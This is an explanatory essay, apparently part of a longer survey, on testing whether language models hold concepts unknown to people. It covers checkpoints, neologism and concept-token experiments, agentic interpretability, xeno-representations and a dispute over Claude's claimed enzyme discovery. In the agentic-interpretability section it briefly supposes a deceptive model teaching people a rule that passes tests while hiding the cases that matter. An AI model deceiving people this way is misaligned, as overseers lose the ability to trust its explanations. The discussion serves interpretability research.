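Most developers of open models publish only the finished versions, but a few also publish training checkpoints. Examples from 2025 include Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2, Apertus from a group of Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre, and SmolLM3 from the company Hugging Face. Olmo 3 is especially useful because Ai2 also released its training data, so researchers can search the data for earlier appearances of an idea.

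Much of the 2026 research on checkpoints still uses the Pythia models from 2023. These models are good for studying how a network learns grammar, but they are very unlikely to have learned anything that people don't know.

The models that might have new concepts are mostly closed to outsiders. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which the developers of the most advanced models often keep private. For now, only those developers can run the full checkpoint test on these models.

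### Teaching a model a new word

Researchers can also teach a language model a concept by giving it a new word. A model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In neologism learning, researchers add one new word and train only its embedding, leaving the model's other weights unchanged.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. To teach the idea of a one-sentence answer, they ended each question with a request for "a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word, and paired it with a one-sentence reply. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make such replies more likely than the model's usual ones. They used 2,100 examples for each concept and tested the word on 100 new questions.

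They measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples the new word closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening answers to about two sentences.

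The researchers also asked Gemma what the new word meant. They then replaced the word with Gemma's description, or with a synonym it had suggested, and measured the effect again. They call this plug-in evaluation. These are some of the results:

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
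| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

(A figure above 100% means that the effect was stronger than in the training examples.)

The descriptions are impressive because nobody had trained Gemma to describe these words. But a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, produced the final versions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a list of questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have picked up on the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content. Hewitt also says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

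Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

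Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms show that a description can work very well on a model and still teach a person nothing, or the wrong thing, so a plug-in evaluation can't replace a test with people.

### A word for what a stronger model prefers

An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes closer to teaching a concept from a stronger model. They trained a word in Gemma to mean "an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than the usual one". Nobody had written down what makes Gemini assign an answer a high probability, so Gemma had to learn the concept from examples. It succeeded on 67% of new questions, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in its prompt instead.

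Brevity, a familiar concept, may explain much of this success. The researchers trained this word together with two others, one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. When they used only the word for short answers, 72% of Gemma's replies were more probable under Gemini, compared with 67% for the word that was supposed to mean "more probable under Gemini".

Brevity is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers asked for an answer that was both probable and full of numbers, only 4% of replies were short, but 24% were more probable to Gemini. With examples in the prompt, the figures were 6% and 11%. So the word seems to have taught Gemma something besides brevity, but much less than one would infer from the 67%. A good control for any new concept is to check whether a word for something simpler works just as well.

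### Learning a word from its definition

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, also train the embedding of a single new word in a frozen model, but from definitions instead of examples of the behaviour. They take several paragraphs that define a concept, replace the concept's name with the new word and train the embedding to help the model predict the text.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with "recasting", a technique in which a language teacher repeats a student's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. If a student says "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" The researchers gave the model 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes:

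| Instruction to the model | Recasts when there was a mistake | Corrections when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of correcting mistakes | 23% | 8% |
| Use "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| Use the new word | 62% | 54% |
| Use "recasting", with all the definitions in the prompt | 94% | 90% |

The new word worked much better than the ordinary name, which mostly led the model to point out mistakes explicitly. Putting the definitions in the prompt produced the most recasts, but the model then "corrected" nearly everything and asked a follow-up question, as instructed, only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the new word.

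A word for "hallucinations", meaning false answers that sound plausible, was less successful. When Sastre and Rosá told the model not to produce them, false answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9% of the total, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%. The model mostly declined to answer more often, and had not learned to tell which of its answers were wrong.

### What does a new word show about existing knowledge?

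When a new word works, the simplest explanation is that the model already had most of what it needed, because the word changes only one input and the weights stay frozen. Gemma, for example, must have been able to flatter people before it had a new word for flattery. Neologism learning is therefore an extreme form of the elicitation tests that train only a small part of a model.

But an embedding can also carry new information. Sastre and Rosá describe earlier work in which researchers trained a single embedding until a frozen model could use it to reproduce a long text exactly. A new word's embedding could therefore store its training examples, so the word has to work on examples it wasn't trained on.

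Sastre and Rosá compared a concept their model knew with one it couldn't have known. They trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. The model answered factual questions correctly when they used the first word. When they used the second, it treated the word as the name of a famous tower in Uruguay and could make jokes and analogies about it, but often invented names, dates and heights that contradicted the article.

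This suggests that the new word mainly activated existing knowledge. The model already knew about towers and Montevideo, so one embedding could refer to both, but the embedding didn't reliably add the details. The evidence is limited because the researchers used only ten prompts for each tower and judged the answers informally.

We learn much less when a new word fails. For example, the word for long answers closed only 36% of the gap, although Gemma could presumably write longer answers.

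A new word could also help show when the model learned a concept. We could train one at each checkpoint, using the same examples from the finished model, and find the first checkpoint where the word works on new examples. The model must have had most of the necessary knowledge by then. If an earlier checkpoint could learn the concept only when we trained all its weights, the lesson probably taught it something it lacked. As in chess, we would need control lessons on equally difficult concepts.

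### Letting the model teach a person

A language model can also explain itself, which AlphaZero can't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes using this ability in "agentic interpretability", where the model talks with a person, keeps track of what they understand and adapts its explanations to help them learn how it works.

The paper describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positions, then create puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The grandmasters in the real study were given only lines of moves and couldn't ask questions.

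To test whether the person has learned the concept, we show them new examples and ask what the model would say about each. If *c*<sub>i</sub> is the model's answer for example *i* and *ĉ*<sub>i</sub> is the person's prediction, the score is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = c_i]$$

Suppose the concept is the model's standard for a good reply. After a conversation with the model, a person might learn that it rates flowery language highly and use this to predict its ratings of new replies. When nobody can get the right answers from the model, the paper suggests measuring performance on a real task instead, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

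The accuracy score needs controls. If the model rates 90% of replies as good, a person who always predicts "good" will score 90% without learning anything. We should therefore also test people before the conversation, and compare them with people who discussed a different concept. Asking people to predict is also a weaker test than asking them to use the concept, because someone might learn to predict when a neuron fires without being able to do anything with that knowledge.

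The model may also be an unreliable teacher. The paper acknowledges that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and that the method relies on the model's cooperation. People taught a fluent but false explanation should do badly at predicting new examples, so the test offers some protection against honest mistakes. It offers less against a deceptive model, which could teach people a rule that works on the test but leaves out the cases that matter.

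Every conversation is different, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. The paper suggests asking the model for a written summary at the end. We could give that summary to a second group of people and test them on the same examples. If they did as well as the first group, other researchers could reuse the summary as a lesson. The paper doesn't report any experiments, so we don't yet know how well people would learn.

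### Could there be concepts that people can't learn?

Agentic interpretability assumes that people can learn at least some of what models know. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether a model might also use distinctions that no human concept can adequately express. They call these xeno-representations and define them as:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

Here *M* contains the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* contains only the ones that people can adequately interpret. A xeno-representation would have no adequate counterpart among human concepts. This is a stricter requirement than being a concept that people lack, because people may later understand a chess idea that they lack now.

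Part of their case is mathematical. There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to divide a network's *N* possible internal states into two groups. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 states, which allows about 10<sup>308</sup> divisions. People could never describe more than a tiny fraction of these divisions.

This shows only that indescribable distinctions are possible. A row of ten light switches has as many states and divisions, and it contains no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a model makes no use of most divisions, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people can't express.

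Their better argument is that researchers' search methods favor human concepts. Probes can only test for concepts that somebody has already defined, so they will keep finding human concepts whatever else a model contains. Most known features look familiar, but that is therefore weak evidence that the rest do too.

They propose looking for an internal structure that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and that nobody can describe well. For example, they imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. A person might say all four involve a violated expectation, but the model might use a narrower distinction that predicts which violated expectations count.

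The first two conditions are testable, but the third is much harder to establish. A failure to describe something may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. For instance, the unnamed grammar features in BLOOM could be xeno-representations, ordinary ideas or artefacts of the crosscoder.

A xeno-representation could easily pass a teaching test with a machine student, because the student might share its teacher's architecture and could study thousands of examples without putting anything into words. People might study the same concept and make no progress. We'd then conclude that the concept was teachable if we tested only machine students, and we might conclude that it didn't exist if we tested only people.

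But these results wouldn't prove that people can't learn the concept. The lesson might have been too short, or the examples might have required too much calculation. A fair test would use the same kind of lesson to teach people a human concept that machine students find equally hard. If people learned the human concept but repeatedly failed to learn the new one, even with different explanations and plenty of time, the case for a xeno-representation would be much stronger.

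People might also learn to recognize a distinction they can't describe. Some of what the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero may have been like this. So we should score people's predictions as well as their descriptions. Someone who predicts new examples accurately has learned something about the concept, even if no existing word fits it.

### Who discovered the enzyme system first?

A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to establish that an idea is new to people. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and much gene editing is now based on it. According to ABC Color's *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de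 su IA Claude* (2026), about 950 Claude agents analysed DNA for 21 hours and found the new system in viruses that infect bacteria. Independent scientists had not yet reviewed the result, and nobody knew what the system did.

Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the announcement soon caused controversy. Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the system at the University of Copenhagen, says he described it in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. He suspects that the AI took his ideas. He also says that the new finding matches his team's work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

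Both sides have a reasonable case. The enzyme system exists in nature and the agents were searching DNA databases, so Claude could have found it without Mestre's work. Scientists often make the same discovery independently. But Mestre says his team had given Claude its findings before the announcement, and outsiders can't inspect the training data or the full record of the search to see whether there is a connection.

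If Mestre is right that the two findings match, a few biologists had already discovered the system, even if Claude found it independently. Whether Claude used his team's work still matters a great deal for credit and for judging what Claude can do on its own.

The case also shows a weakness in checking novelty against published records. Chess has centuries of published games, but in biology a laboratory may leave an important result unpublished for years. A search of every published paper could then wrongly suggest that nobody knew about it.

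Training records and old checkpoints could help settle where Claude's finding came from. Anthropic could let independent investigators search the training data for the Copenhagen team's results. It could also repeat Claude's original search, with the same databases and instructions, using a version of Claude from before the team shared its data. If that version found the system too, Claude didn't need the team's data. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be worse at biology.

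Neither check would show how much people had guided the search. To find out, investigators would need the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents, including any they gave partway through. The investigators could then have scientists who had never heard of the system repeat the search with only general directions.

As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even an undisputed discovery would not show that Claude had a new concept, because Claude may have applied familiar methods to a huge amount of data. A new concept here might be an unfamiliar way of recognizing which DNA patterns are worth investigating. Anthropic could test for one by teaching Claude's method to biologists or to a weaker model and seeing whether they found other unknown systems more often than a control group.
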